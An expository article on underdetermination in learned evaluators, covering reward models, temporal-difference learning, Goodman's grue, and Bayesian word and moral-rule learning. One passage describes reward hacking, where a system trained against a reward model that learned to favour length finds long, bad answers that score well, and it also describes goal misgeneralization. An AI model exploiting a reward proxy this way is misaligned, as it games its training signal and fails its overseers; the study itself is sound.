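# Which concept a learned evaluator tracks when its training examples fit several

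## What does it mean for examples to leave the concept undetermined?

A learned evaluator is a system that learns from examples how to value situations, actions or texts. The human brain contains such systems, which let a person feel that a plan is good or bad before carrying it out. Engineers build artificial ones to train game-playing agents and chatbots. Both kinds learn from concrete examples, such as a sweet taste, a won game, or an answer that a human judge preferred to another. These examples usually fit several concepts at once. A child who has only ever seen people smile when someone helps them could come to value smiles or people being better off, and the child's behavior so far would look the same either way. The difference shows only in a new case where someone smiles without being better off, or the reverse. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and machine learning researchers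 mostly call it underspecification.

### Where the labels come from

Each training example carries a label, which is a verdict on that example. In the brain, the labels come from innate signals, which are reactions that the genome fixes, such as pain or pleasure at sweetness. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* estimates that there are roughly 100 of these signals, each depending on different genes. Sweetness is rewarding to an animal short of energy, while bitterness, a sign of possible poison, is punishing.

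The brain then learns to value things that no innate signal covers. Midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine respond to an unexpected sip of juice. If a tone regularly comes before the juice, their response to the juice shrinks and a response to the tone grows, a shift that *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* calls transfer. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay on the work of the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, extends the idea to abstract thought. In Byrnes's model, a mostly hardwired part of the brain, centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem, issues the innate signals, and other circuits learn to predict those signals from whatever concepts the rest of the brain has formed. The details of the model are far from confirmed. Dopamine is also not purely a value signal. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different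 informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats also followed errors in predicting cues that had no value.

A value function does a similar job in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the total reward that the agent can expect from a starting situation s if it keeps acting as it does now:

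V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ], starting from s₀ = s

Here each a is an action, R is the reward function, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The reward function, usually a rule in the programmer's code, supplies the labels, but only indirectly. The agent observes immediate rewards and never observes value itself, a difficulty that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts at the center of the subject. Temporal-difference learning gets around it by using the next estimate as part of the label for the current one. After each step the program makes this change:

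V(now) ← V(now) + α × [ r + V(next) − V(now) ]

where r is the reward from that step and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a corridor leads to a door and the door leads to food worth 1, with all estimates starting at 0 and α at ½. The first trip raises the door's value to 0.5 and leaves the corridor at 0. The second raises the door to 0.75 and the corridor to 0.25. Value spreads backward from the reward to whatever reliably precedes it. The bracketed term is the prediction error, and dopamine neurons behave much like it. When an expected reward fails to arrive, they reduce their firing at the moment it was due, one of the findings that *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) cites in the rule's favor.

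A reward model scores texts. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives the usual recipe. Developers take a language model that already follows instructions, replace the layer that chooses the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on pairs of answers. The labels are preferences: a judge has marked one answer in each pair as better. The judge may be a person or, in a variant that Murphy also covers, another AI model. A formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

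P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 has a chance of about 88 percent. Training adjusts the network until it scores the answers that the judges preferred above the ones they rejected. Developers then use the scores as rewards for training another model.

### The definition and an example

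Let X be the set of all cases an evaluator could be given, and let a concept be a rule c that labels every case in X good or bad. A training set is a list of labeled cases (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and a concept fits it if c(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. Let C be the set of concepts the evaluator could learn. The training set underdetermines the concept if C contains two concepts, c₁ and c₂, that both fit it but disagree on at least one case x* in X, so that c₁(x*) ≠ c₂(x*). Such an x* is a diverging case.

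If C can contain any rule, then every incomplete training set underdetermines the concept, because k unlabeled cases leave 2ᵏ rules that fit. Twenty yes-or-no features make 1,048,576 possible cases, so after a thousand of them are labeled, 2 to the power of 1,047,576 rules still fit. Most of these rules are arbitrary, and no learner would reach them. Underdetermination becomes a problem when the examples fit two concepts that a learner might plausibly reach.

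Two reward models disagree when they rank some pair of texts differently. A difference in scores is not enough, because adding 10 to every score changes no comparison. Real models also make some errors on their training data, and the definition in *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) allows for this. It covers models whose error stays under a small threshold, both on the training data and on held-out data of the same kind, but whose predictions conflict on data from elsewhere.

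Suppose a learner watches scenes that are labeled "good" when someone gets help. In every such scene, the person who gets help also smiles at the learner.

| Case | Label | "is better off" | "smiles" | "smiles at me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by helps up a fallen cyclist, who smiles at the learner | good | good | good | good |
| A nurse eases a patient's pain, and the patient smiles at the learner | good | good | good | good |
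| A man's shopping bag splits, nobody stops, and he does not smile | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Diverging case: a woman smiles at the learner while a swindler empties her savings account | none | bad | good | good |
| Abstract case: a policy will give cleaner water to people not yet born | none | good | no clear verdict | no clear verdict |

All three concepts fit all three labels. The designer intended "is better off", and the other two are correlates of it, but nothing in the labels shows which one the designer intended. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about classifiers, that people define a task and the data do not contain it.

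The example of the swindled woman distinguishes "is better off" from both "smiles" and "smiles at the learner", but it does not distinguish those two correlates from each other. An example of a cyclist who is better off and smiles only at the passer-by would do that, because he smiles but not at the learner.

The water policy raises a further difficulty because there is no face to look at. A learner that tracks smiles might treat the policy as worthless, have no reaction to it, or extend the concept to smiles that the policy will cause decades from now. The labels do not favor any of these. Even "is better off" is hard to apply here, because if the policy also changes which people come to exist, there may be nobody who would have been worse off without it. The learner's evaluation of an abstract case therefore depends on both which concept it acquired and how it extends that concept.

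Working reward models show the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports on 25 that performed about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Using a reward model to train another system makes cases where reward models diverge more likely to arise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this happens because judges compared answers from one source, while the system in training gradually produces different kinds of answers, including styles and lengths that were rare in the comparisons. If longer answers tended to be better in the original pairs, a reward model may have learned to score length, and a system trained for high scores will find long, bad answers that score well.

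### Noisy labels and wrong rewards

Underdetermination is easy to confuse with bad labels, but it can occur when every label is correct. In the running example, the intended concept fits all the labels perfectly, but so do other concepts. In reinforcement learning, this condition underlies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent that received correct rewards throughout training competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. Bad labels cause a different problem, because the intended concept no longer fits all of them. If a tired judge occasionally marks a helpful scene "bad", the errors are random, so they don't consistently favor any rival concept, and further examples outweigh them. A systematically wrong reward is more serious because it favors a particular rival. If the judge marks every smiling scene "good", including swindles, then "smiles" fits the labels better than "is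 better off", and more labels from that judge increase its advantage.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) draw a closely related distinction between underspecification and what they call structural failure, where the best possible training score requires using a correlate. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, and their judgment may have used information not in the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse.

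The distinction suggests a test. If the fault is structural, two training runs that differ only in their random starting point should go wrong in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues compared such runs on systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every application, models with equal scores in training behaved differently under stress tests. Such disagreement points to underdetermination, but agreement would not rule it out, because something in the learning method could push all the runs toward the same correlate.

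### Grue and the red pixel

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem in 1946. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) retells it with a current date. In this version, a thing is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, which fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for 2030. Everyone expects green, and Goodman's challenge was to say what entitles us to expect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes this as separating the predicates that we may project onto new cases from those that we may not.

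Aaronson and colleagues give a modern version of the puzzle. A network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and in every training image the top-left pixel happens to be red. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended concept outputs x. A rival concept outputs x XOR y, which equals x when the pixel is red and reverses it when the pixel is yellow, so it labels a cat with a yellow pixel as a dog. Both concepts fit the training images perfectly, and a neural network can represent them about equally easily.

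Aaronson and colleagues grant that nobody expects a practical system to do this, but they object that the classical theorems about learning cannot explain why it doesn't happen. The smiling example is harder to dismiss than either puzzle. We can dismiss grue at once by common sense, but "smiles" and "is better off" are both ordinary concepts, and a learner could reasonably arrive at either.

### Why more of the same does not help

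Suppose that someone adds a million more photographs, all with a red pixel. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds between two concepts:

P(c₁ | data) / P(c₂ | data) = [ P(data | c₁) / P(data | c₂) ] × [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

When the two concepts give an example the same label, that label is equally probable under both, so the example doesn't change the odds between them. Even a million such examples leave the odds unchanged. This assumes that the concept didn't influence which examples the learner saw. If a teacher picks examples to illustrate a concept, the choice of examples is also evidence about the concept.

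Even a large sample may contain no diverging cases. If they make up one case in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 misses them about 37 percent of the time. When one does appear, it is a single label among thousands, so a learner that minimizes average error can treat it as noise with almost no increase in that error. Aaronson and colleagues prove that the number of examples that guarantees good performance in use grows roughly as 1/ρ, where ρ is the frequency in training of the most underrepresented kind of case divided by its frequency in use. If that kind of case is a hundred times rarer in training, the guarantee requires about a hundred times as many examples, and if it never occurs in training, there is no guarantee.

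A different kind of example does help. One correctly labeled photograph of a cat with a yellow pixel rules out the XOR concept. Teney and colleagues discuss the more realistic case of birds, which mostly appear in photographs against natural backgrounds. A classifier can do well by recognizing either the bird or the background, and photographs of birds in city streets distinguish the two. Teney and colleagues also point out that held-out images from the same collection have the same correlation between birds and backgrounds, so a good score on them is no evidence that the classifier learned to recognize the bird.

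### Simpler in which language?

Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. In English, "green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date that the evidence gives no reason to include. But if "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, people whose basic color words are "grue" and "bleen" must define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter". In their language, the definition of "green" has the superfluous date. Similarly, one could set up the classifier's parameters so that x XOR y is easy to express and x is complicated.

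Algorithmic information theory limits how much the choice of language can affect description length. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, the length of the shortest description differs by at most a constant k, whatever is being described, because a program of length k can translate one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for long descriptions, but for concepts as short as "green" and "grue", the translator may be longer than either description, so which concept is simpler can depend on the language.

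"Choose the simpler concept" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the language in which simplicity is measured. For an actual learner, that language is whatever its makeup and past learning have made easy to compute. A creature born with a face detector can easily compute "smiles" but has to construct "is better off" from many parts. A model trained on a lot of text about human welfare may already represent both. Goodman's own solution also appealed to history, since we have used "green" in far more past predictions than "grue". Aaronson and colleagues instead assume that the world is already divided into features, and favor hypotheses that depend on few of them. Each proposal is an account of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one fitting concept over another before it sees a case where they disagree. The learner needs some such bias because the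 labels alone don't determine which concept to choose.

### What "tracking" a concept can mean

Under the formal definition, the concept an evaluator tracks is the set of verdicts it would give on all possible cases. So an evaluator tracks smiles if it approves of every smiling scene, including the swindle, and of no others. Experiments mostly measure these verdicts, using a sample of cases that fit one candidate concept but not another.

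On another reading, the concept an evaluator tracks is the one whose representation drives its verdicts. Two evaluators can then track different concepts even if they always give the same verdicts. A figure with three straight sides always has three angles, so a detector of sides and a detector of angles would agree on every possible figure while working differently. An evaluator may also represent a concept without using it. For example, it could have a good representation of "is better off" but base its verdicts on its representation of smiles.

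On another reading, the learner's concept is the one it would endorse on reflection. A person who warms to the smiling woman will usually take the reaction back on hearing about her savings account. Goodman described a method of this kind, in which one adjusts general principles and particular judgments to each other until they agree. Philosophers later named it reflective equilibrium. A bare value function has no such process, so this reading doesn't apply to it.

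Philosophers who study how mental states come to be about things have long debated an example that bears on these distinctions. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its pond such things are mostly flies, but it also snaps at passing black specks. Philosophers agree about what the frog snaps at but disagree about what the state in its visual system represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* lays out the positions. Jerry Fodor argued that evolution cannot settle the question, because where flies and dark specks always go together, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. For example, hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. But in the frog's case both properties played a causal role, since its ancestors got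 fed by detecting dark specks.

Ruth Millikan holds that the state means "frog food", because snapping helped frogs survive only when food was there. Karen Neander holds that it means "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's visual system does not respond to nutritional value, so evolution could not have selected it for doing so. Nicholas Agar combines them into "small, dark, moving food". The three disagree about whether a frog that snaps at an inedible speck has made a mistake, but they all predict that it will snap. Neander seems right about what triggers the snap. Millikan's answer describes what the snapping is for, which is the frog's counterpart of an intended concept.

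Paul Pietroski invented a case in which reflection could play a part, unlike in the frog's. Creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that lets them see red and enjoy it. Each morning they climb a hill to look at something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. If a red flag is planted among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk over to it. Their verdicts track red, and on Neander's account so does the representation behind them, even though the trait was useful because it kept them safe. A kimu that could find out what snorf do would presumably avoid the flag, though it might still like red.

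## Which concept do people infer when the examples fit several?

People often learn a concept from examples that also fit many other concepts. When a child hears an adult call a passing Dalmatian a "dog", the word could mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all animals, all spotted things or just that one animal. Yet two- and three-year-olds usually work out roughly what such words mean from a few examples, without anyone pointing out things the words don't apply to. Psychologists have explained this with a theory of how learners weigh candidate concepts. Some have extended the theory to moral rules, which children learn largely from reprimands.

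*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) starts with an example in which an adult calls one Dalmatian a "fep" and then calls three more Dalmatians "feps". After the three new examples, "fep" seems more likely to mean Dalmatian, because if it meant dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence that all four were Dalmatians. Ruling out meanings can't explain this change, because every kind of animal that fitted the first example also fits the other three. Counting associations can't explain it either, because the features of dogs and the features of Dalmatians have both accompanied the word every time.

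### The size principle

In the Bayesian account, the learner starts with a set of candidate concepts, each covering some set of cases. Each candidate has a prior probability, which reflects everything the learner believed before seeing the examples, such as that words usually name whole objects and not the front halves of them. Each candidate also has a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing these particular examples if that candidate is correct. If the examples are random draws from the concept, a concept that covers K cases gives each case a probability of 1/K. For n examples, the likelihood is therefore

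P(examples | c) = (1 / size(c))ⁿ if c contains all the examples, and 0 otherwise

The probability of each candidate after the examples is its prior times its likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting preference for small concepts is called the size principle.

A friend rolls a 1, a 4, a 1 and a 2, using either a four-sided or an eight-sided die. Both dice can produce this sequence, but *Do we have a unified moral faculty?* (Fu, 2023) calculates that it is 16 times as likely with the four-sided die. The same reasoning applies to concepts. Three examples have a likelihood of (1/4)³ = 1/64 under a concept that covers 4 cases, and (1/8)³ = 1/512 under one that covers 8. The examples therefore favor the smaller concept by 8 to 1, even though none of them contradicts the larger one.

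How far a learner should generalize also depends on the prior. Suppose the larger concept contains the smaller, as "dog" contains "Dalmatian". The probability that the word applies to a poodle is the total probability of all the candidate concepts that include poodles. Here only "dog" does, so it is the probability of the larger concept.

| Examples seen, all Dalmatians | Odds gained by the smaller concept | Chance that a poodle is a fep, if both concepts started out equal | The same chance, if the larger concept started out four times as probable |
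|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 6% | 20% |

The last column matches intuition about feps. After one Dalmatian the learner favors dogs, and after three it favors Dalmatians. The prior is counted only once, but the size of a concept is counted again with every example, so enough examples can outweigh any prior short of certainty.

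A learner needs a prior that favors some concepts over others. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set of objects started out equally probable, the best candidate would always be the set containing only the examples, and the learner would never generalize. The size principle on its own also favors a concept that includes every correlate the examples share, because adding a correlate makes a concept narrower or leaves it the same size. For example, in the scenes where a person gets help and smiles at the learner, "is better off" and "is better off and smiles at me" both fit the labels, but the second covers fewer cases.

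### Experiments with feps

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum tested the theory in three experiments with adults and preschool children. In the first, adults saw either one or three examples of a new word, then picked which of 24 test objects the word also applied to. The three examples all came from a narrow category such as Dalmatians, a middle one such as dogs, or a broad one such as animals. For each set of examples, the test objects included two matches at the narrow level, two more at the middle level and four at the broad level. Adults who saw three examples generalized only as far as the narrowest category that contained all three. With one example, they were less certain and chose matches gradually less often as the categories got broader.

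Three- and four-year-olds responded much as adults did when they helped a puppet find more of the things it wanted. *Children's Inferences in Generalizing Novel Nouns and Adjectives* reports that they were strongly inclined to think a new word meant "Dalmatian" after seeing three Dalmatians, and less so after seeing one. Their pattern was less sharp than the adults'. Adults also seemed to have an extra prior preference for middle-level categories such as "dog", but the children showed little sign of it.

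Later work has made it less clear that people do anything like this calculation. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found that several narrow examples led to narrow generalization only when participants saw them all at the same time. When the examples came one after another, the effect disappeared, even with six examples instead of three. The formula does not include timing. Spencer and colleagues concluded that the effect arises from attention, memory and visual comparison, since similarities among Dalmatians stand out when they are side by side. Xu and Tenenbaum could reply that their theory describes which inferences are reasonable, not the mental process behind them. But the finding matters for learned values, because a child's rewards and reprimands usually arrive hours or days apart.

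Experiments with strings of syllables raise another difficulty. In *Learning multiple rules simultaneously*, the strings followed a repetition pattern and also had a restriction on their first or last syllable. Equally many strings satisfy each regularity, so the size principle gives no reason to prefer either. Participants nevertheless learned the restriction on the edge syllable better. How noticeable a regularity is can apparently matter more than how many cases it covers.

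### Chosen examples and labeled cases

The formula for the likelihood assumes that the examples come from the concept itself. A teacher who knows what "fep" means and picks out a few feps to show the class meets this condition. Now suppose that animals wander past in no particular order, and the teacher says of each one whether it is a fep. The concept determines the labels, but has no influence on which animals appear. If f(x) is how often case x turns up, then

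P(x, y | c) = f(x) if c gives x the label y, and 0 otherwise

The size of the concept no longer matters. In a world of 12 equally common cases, the probability of drawing three particular cases that both concepts label "fep" is (1/12)³, or 1/1,728, whichever concept is correct. These examples leave the odds between the concepts unchanged, as did the million photographs that all had a red pixel. Only a case that the two concepts label differently would shift the odds, such as a poodle that the teacher says isn't a fep.

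People seem to be sensitive to this difference. Xu (2007), in *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning*, taught children and adults words for unfamiliar kinds of objects. Either a knowledgeable teacher chose which objects to name, or the learners chose the objects and then heard the names. Both age groups applied the words only to the most similar objects when the teacher had chosen, but not when they had chosen themselves. If learners pick three similar objects, the similarity reflects their own choice and isn't evidence that the word has a narrow meaning.

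A child's rewards and reprimands can meet either condition. A parent who explains a rule by describing a few clear violations is choosing examples, but most reprimands are reactions to whatever has just happened. If the child notices everything that happens, including what passes without comment, these events are labeled cases, and the size principle gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. The child can then learn from the parent's silence. When a brother lets the milk drip off the table and nobody scolds him, that is evidence that the rule covers only spilling, though it is weak evidence if the parent may not have seen.

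A child might also remember only the reprimands. Reprimands are drawn from the violations, so the size principle applies, but a rule's "size" is now how often it is broken. Suppose one rule forbids causing spills, and a wider one also forbids leaving them. If the child causes half of the spills that could bring a reprimand, three reprimands for causing spills favor the narrower rule by 2³, or 8 to 1. If the child causes nine in ten, the same three reprimands favor it by only (10/9)³, or about 1.4 to 1.

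The size principle applies least well to innate signals. A burn hurts whenever a finger touches something hot, and nobody chooses the burns to illustrate a concept of danger. The pairs of answers that train a reward model are usually labeled cases too, rather than examples chosen to illustrate a concept, because developers collect the answers before the judge labels them. In both settings, any preference for a narrow concept has to come from something other than the size principle.

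### Banning an act or banning an outcome

Many moral rules forbid an act without requiring people to prevent others from doing it. Most people don't read "don't steal" as an instruction to minimize thefts, for example. A rule is act-based if it only forbids producing an outcome, and consequence-based if it also forbids letting the outcome happen or persist. Anything that violates the act-based version of a rule also violates the consequence-based version, so a child who only sees reprimands for producing the outcome has examples that fit both.

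In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) proposed that the size principle explains why people settle on the act-based version. In their experiments, participants saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and inferred what it forbade. For example, if the only known violation is a boy putting a truck on a shelf, has a girl who sees a truck there and leaves it also broken the rule? Participants inferred that the rule was act-based after seeing a single violation in which someone intentionally caused the outcome.

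That result is stronger than the size principle alone predicts. If the act-based rule covers half as many cases as the consequence-based one, one example favors it by only 2 to 1. A learner starting from even odds would become 90 percent confident after one example only if the act-based rule covered a ninth as many cases. It is more plausible that participants already expected rules to be act-based.

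Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people acquire this expectation from the many act-based rules they have already learned, as an alternative to the explanation that it is innate. They call it an overhypothesis, Nelson Goodman's term for a generalization about generalizations. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found each bag to be all one color will guess the color of all the marbles in a new bag after seeing one. Similarly, someone who has met mostly act-based rules needs little evidence to conclude that the next rule is act-based.

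Ayars and Nichols tested this by giving people examples of rules. In one study, participants learned either three consequence-based rules or three act-based ones and were then given a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule forbade allowing the outcome. In another study, learning three consequence-based rules had a greater effect than learning one. In the last study, participants who read about strict liability laws, which punish people even for accidents, were more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

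So earlier rules can change how people read new ones. The experiments don't show that experience created the expectation, because an innate expectation might also change with evidence. It is surprising that so few rules had an effect. A learner might start with no opinion about what share of rules are consequence-based, then meet 98 act-based rules followed by three consequence-based ones. Under the standard formula for estimating a proportion from a uniform prior, the chance that the next rule is consequence-based would be (3 + 1)/(101 + 2), or about 4 percent. Adults whose expectations shift noticeably after three rules are probably treating the experiment's rules as a separate group from the rules they already knew.

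Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) describe in *The development of intent-based moral judgment* how preschoolers often judge an act by its outcome and largely ignore what the person meant to do. Intentions come to count for more between the ages of 4 and 10. This doesn't contradict the findings about act-based rules, because intending an outcome is different from producing it, but it suggests that young children may not read rules as adults do.

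### Rules for one group or for everyone

The clearest test of the size principle in rule learning concerns who a rule applies to. Many rules are parochial, meaning that they apply only to a particular group. For instance, only cashiers may take money from the register. Some psychologists think people have a built-in tendency to treat whatever a group does as a norm for that group alone. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) asked in *Rational learners and parochial norms* whether people might instead learn who a rule applies to from statistical evidence.

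In one study, 480 adults saw an island of about 100 cartoon inhabitants. In all but one condition, the inhabitants belonged to two groups, called Hibbles and Glerks, and about 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. They judged whether the rule also applied to a ribbon-wearer from the other group and to a visitor called a Zorg.

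The experimenters varied how much of the island's population belonged to the group that the violations came from. If that group made up only a fifth of the population and the rule applied to everyone, four violations in a row from it would be a striking coincidence. If it made up four-fifths, they would be unremarkable. Both groups wore ribbons equally often, so a tendency to turn a group's habits into norms could not explain a difference between the conditions. In the remaining condition, only one group lived on the island.

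| Share of the island in the group with the violations | Chance of a rule for everyone, for a Bayesian learner with no prior preference | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Children who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

As predicted, when the violations came from a small minority, adults were more likely to restrict the rule to that group. They also did this when they stated the rule in their own words. But in every condition they applied the rule to everyone more often than the Bayesian learner would. Partington and colleagues call this an inclusivity bias and suggest that people may have learned to expect norms to apply broadly.

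The 120 children, aged 5 to 8, took part in the 20 percent and 80 percent conditions. Seven- and eight-year-olds resembled adults. They applied the rule only to the group with the violations in 33 percent of their usable trials in the 20 percent condition, compared with 18 percent in the 80 percent condition. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied it to everybody, in 62 percent and 58 percent of trials in the two conditions, although their own statements of the rule were somewhat sensitive to the size of the group. If anything, the younger children applied the rule to too many people.

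However, a bias toward inclusive rules does not fully explain the adults' answers. Under the size principle, raising the group's share from 20 to 80 percent should multiply the odds of an inclusive rule by 4⁴, or 256, whatever the learner's prior. The adults' rate rose from 28 to 48 percent, which multiplies the odds by only about 2.4. Even one example should have multiplied them by 4. Careless answers may explain part of the gap, since 12 percent of the adults' trials fit none of the rules under study. Combining people with very different priors would also make the overall increase smaller. Still, people seem to use the size of a group as a rough cue and give it much less weight than the formula prescribes.

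### Short descriptions and shapes

People also prefer some concepts before seeing any examples. The cognitive scientist Jacob Feldman reported in *Nature* in 2000 that the difficulty of learning a concept grows with the length of the shortest logical formula that expresses it. In such experiments, people learn to sort objects that differ in a few yes-or-no features, such as black or white and large or small. The formula for "black" has one term, while the formula for "black and large, or white and small" has four, and people find that concept harder. With three features, a rule that depends on whether the number of "yes" features is odd or even takes ten terms, and people more or less memorize the cases.

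By this measure, the intended concept in the red-pixel example, "cat", has one term and its XOR rival has four, so people should find "cat" easier to learn. Goodman's objection about language applies to Feldman's measure too, but the experiments add evidence about which features people start from. The measure also concerns how hard a concept is to learn when the labels fit only that concept, so it leaves open whether people choose the shorter of two concepts that fit equally well. A Bayesian learner whose prior favored short formulas would choose the shorter one.

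Simplicity and the size principle often favor different concepts, because adding a condition to a concept lengthens its description but reduces the number of cases it covers. "Someone got hurt" is shorter than "someone got hurt because this person intended it", and covers more cases. A learner that prefers short descriptions would start with the broad rule and need several well-chosen examples to shift to the narrow one.

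People also bring a shape bias to word learning. Two-year-olds who learn a name for a new object usually extend it to other objects of the same shape, rather than to those of the same color, size or texture. This bias helps because most of the nouns that children learn early name things that share a shape. Children also seem to be able to learn the bias. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, describe an experiment in which 17-month-olds played weekly with objects that had made-up names, such as "wif" and "dax". Each of the four names went with a single shape in varying colors and materials. After seven weeks the children extended new names by shape, while children who had not taken part did not.

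Feinman and Lake gave small neural networks similar training. The simplest had 60 inputs, 20 each for shape, color and texture, and one layer of 30 hidden units. Before training, it treated the three features alike and matched new objects by shape 35 percent of the time. After training on three examples of each of four categories, it matched by shape 80 percent of the time, even though the shapes, colors and textures in the test were all new. A network that worked from images needed more data. For example, it took six examples of each of eight categories to reach 75 percent.

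The networks had almost no built-in preference for shape. When Feinman and Lake trained them on categories based on color, the networks acquired a color bias instead, and from less data. The shape training was also more consistent than a child's experience, since every category followed shape exactly. Still, the result shows how quickly a learner can acquire a bias that then determines how it interprets later examples. The expectation that rules are act-based may also be learned from earlier examples.

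### Grammar, emotion and imagined agreement

The main rival to the learning account of moral rules holds that much of their structure is innate. Mikhail (2011), in *Elements of moral cognition*, compares this view to Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with a universal grammar. The best-known evidence for it comes from trolley problems. Most people think that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one, but may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Their judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, under which harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. To apply the doctrine, people must distinguish ends, means and side effects. Adults hardly ever teach children these distinctions, so Mikhail concludes that children don't get them from instruction.

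The philosopher Theresa Lopez, who worked with Nichols on the 2016 experiments, replies in *Learning Moral Rules* (2018) that children may have more evidence than this suggests. A child who takes another child's cookie may get a harsher scolding than one who refuses to share. After a few such episodes in different settings, the child could generalize to a distinction between acts and omissions. This is plausible, but it doesn't require the size principle, because the milder scolding for not sharing is itself a label on a diverging case and gives the child direct evidence that the two differ. Nichols does rely on the size principle for double effect, where the harms people intend are a subset of those they foresee. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, contrasts making a classmate cry to create a diversion with setting off a fire alarm and making the classmate cry as a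 side effect.

Nativists have good answers to some of this. The learning account starts from candidate rules that already contain concepts such as agent, intention and cause, and does not explain where the learner got them. It shows that a learner could acquire a distinction by statistical inference, but not that children do. The experiments also leave out much of ordinary morality, including self-defense, duress, provocation and unreasonable risk. May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory has to explain how people learn both wide and narrow rules.

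Others argue that emotion plays the central role, because the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction that the thought of pulling a switch does not. That could explain the difference between the trolley cases without any inference about the scope of a rule. It works less well for a rule about ribbons, because adults adjusted the rule's scope to the evidence even though nobody has strong feelings about ribbons before the experiment. So emotion is not necessary for such distinctions, but it could still drive judgments about pushing people off bridges. Fu, who rejects both the innate grammar and the idea that people are Bayesian learners, accepts that emotions are important in moral thinking.

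People may also judge a new case without inferring a rule from past ones. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* reports experiments in which participants judged whether someone may start using a powerful new kind of fishing hook. Their answers depended on how many other people wanted to use it and how many users it would take to cause harm. A model in which participants imagined everyone interested using the hook predicted their answers better than a model in which they followed existing norms. Levine (2024) proposes that people decide whether they may break a rule by imagining what those affected would agree to. People can use either method to judge cases that no earlier reprimand covered. If they reason in these ways, their judgments depend less on the examples they saw in childhood than the size principle would suggest.

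### Inferring a rule and caring about it

The participants who learned the ribbon rule said who had broken it, but none of the measures recorded whether they disapproved. They may have been like a tourist who works out from a few disapproving looks that people in a certain country don't eat in the street, but doesn't mind if someone does. A learned evaluator has to do more than classify cases correctly, because its verdicts are supposed to move it toward some outcomes and away from others.

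People can learn a rule without finding violations bad, and they can also learn that something is bad without learning a rule against it. Some psychologists have argued that moral judgment rests on values that people attach to actions and outcomes through reinforcement learning. Nichols objects, in an argument that Fu describes, that value alone does not make a moral judgment. A week of rain is bad, but nobody thinks the week has done something wrong.

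In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols argues that the gap between learning a rule and following it is small, because a basic form of rule representation is automatically motivating. An experiment in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) partially supports this. In it, 130 adults chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as silhouettes inside the spots of a die, and the two groups were always the same size. Over 30 trials, some participants got feedback that the die with fewer spots was correct, others got feedback that the die with more spots was correct, and a control group got no feedback. Those given feedback learned these arbitrary rules and kept applying them for 20 more trials after the feedback stopped.

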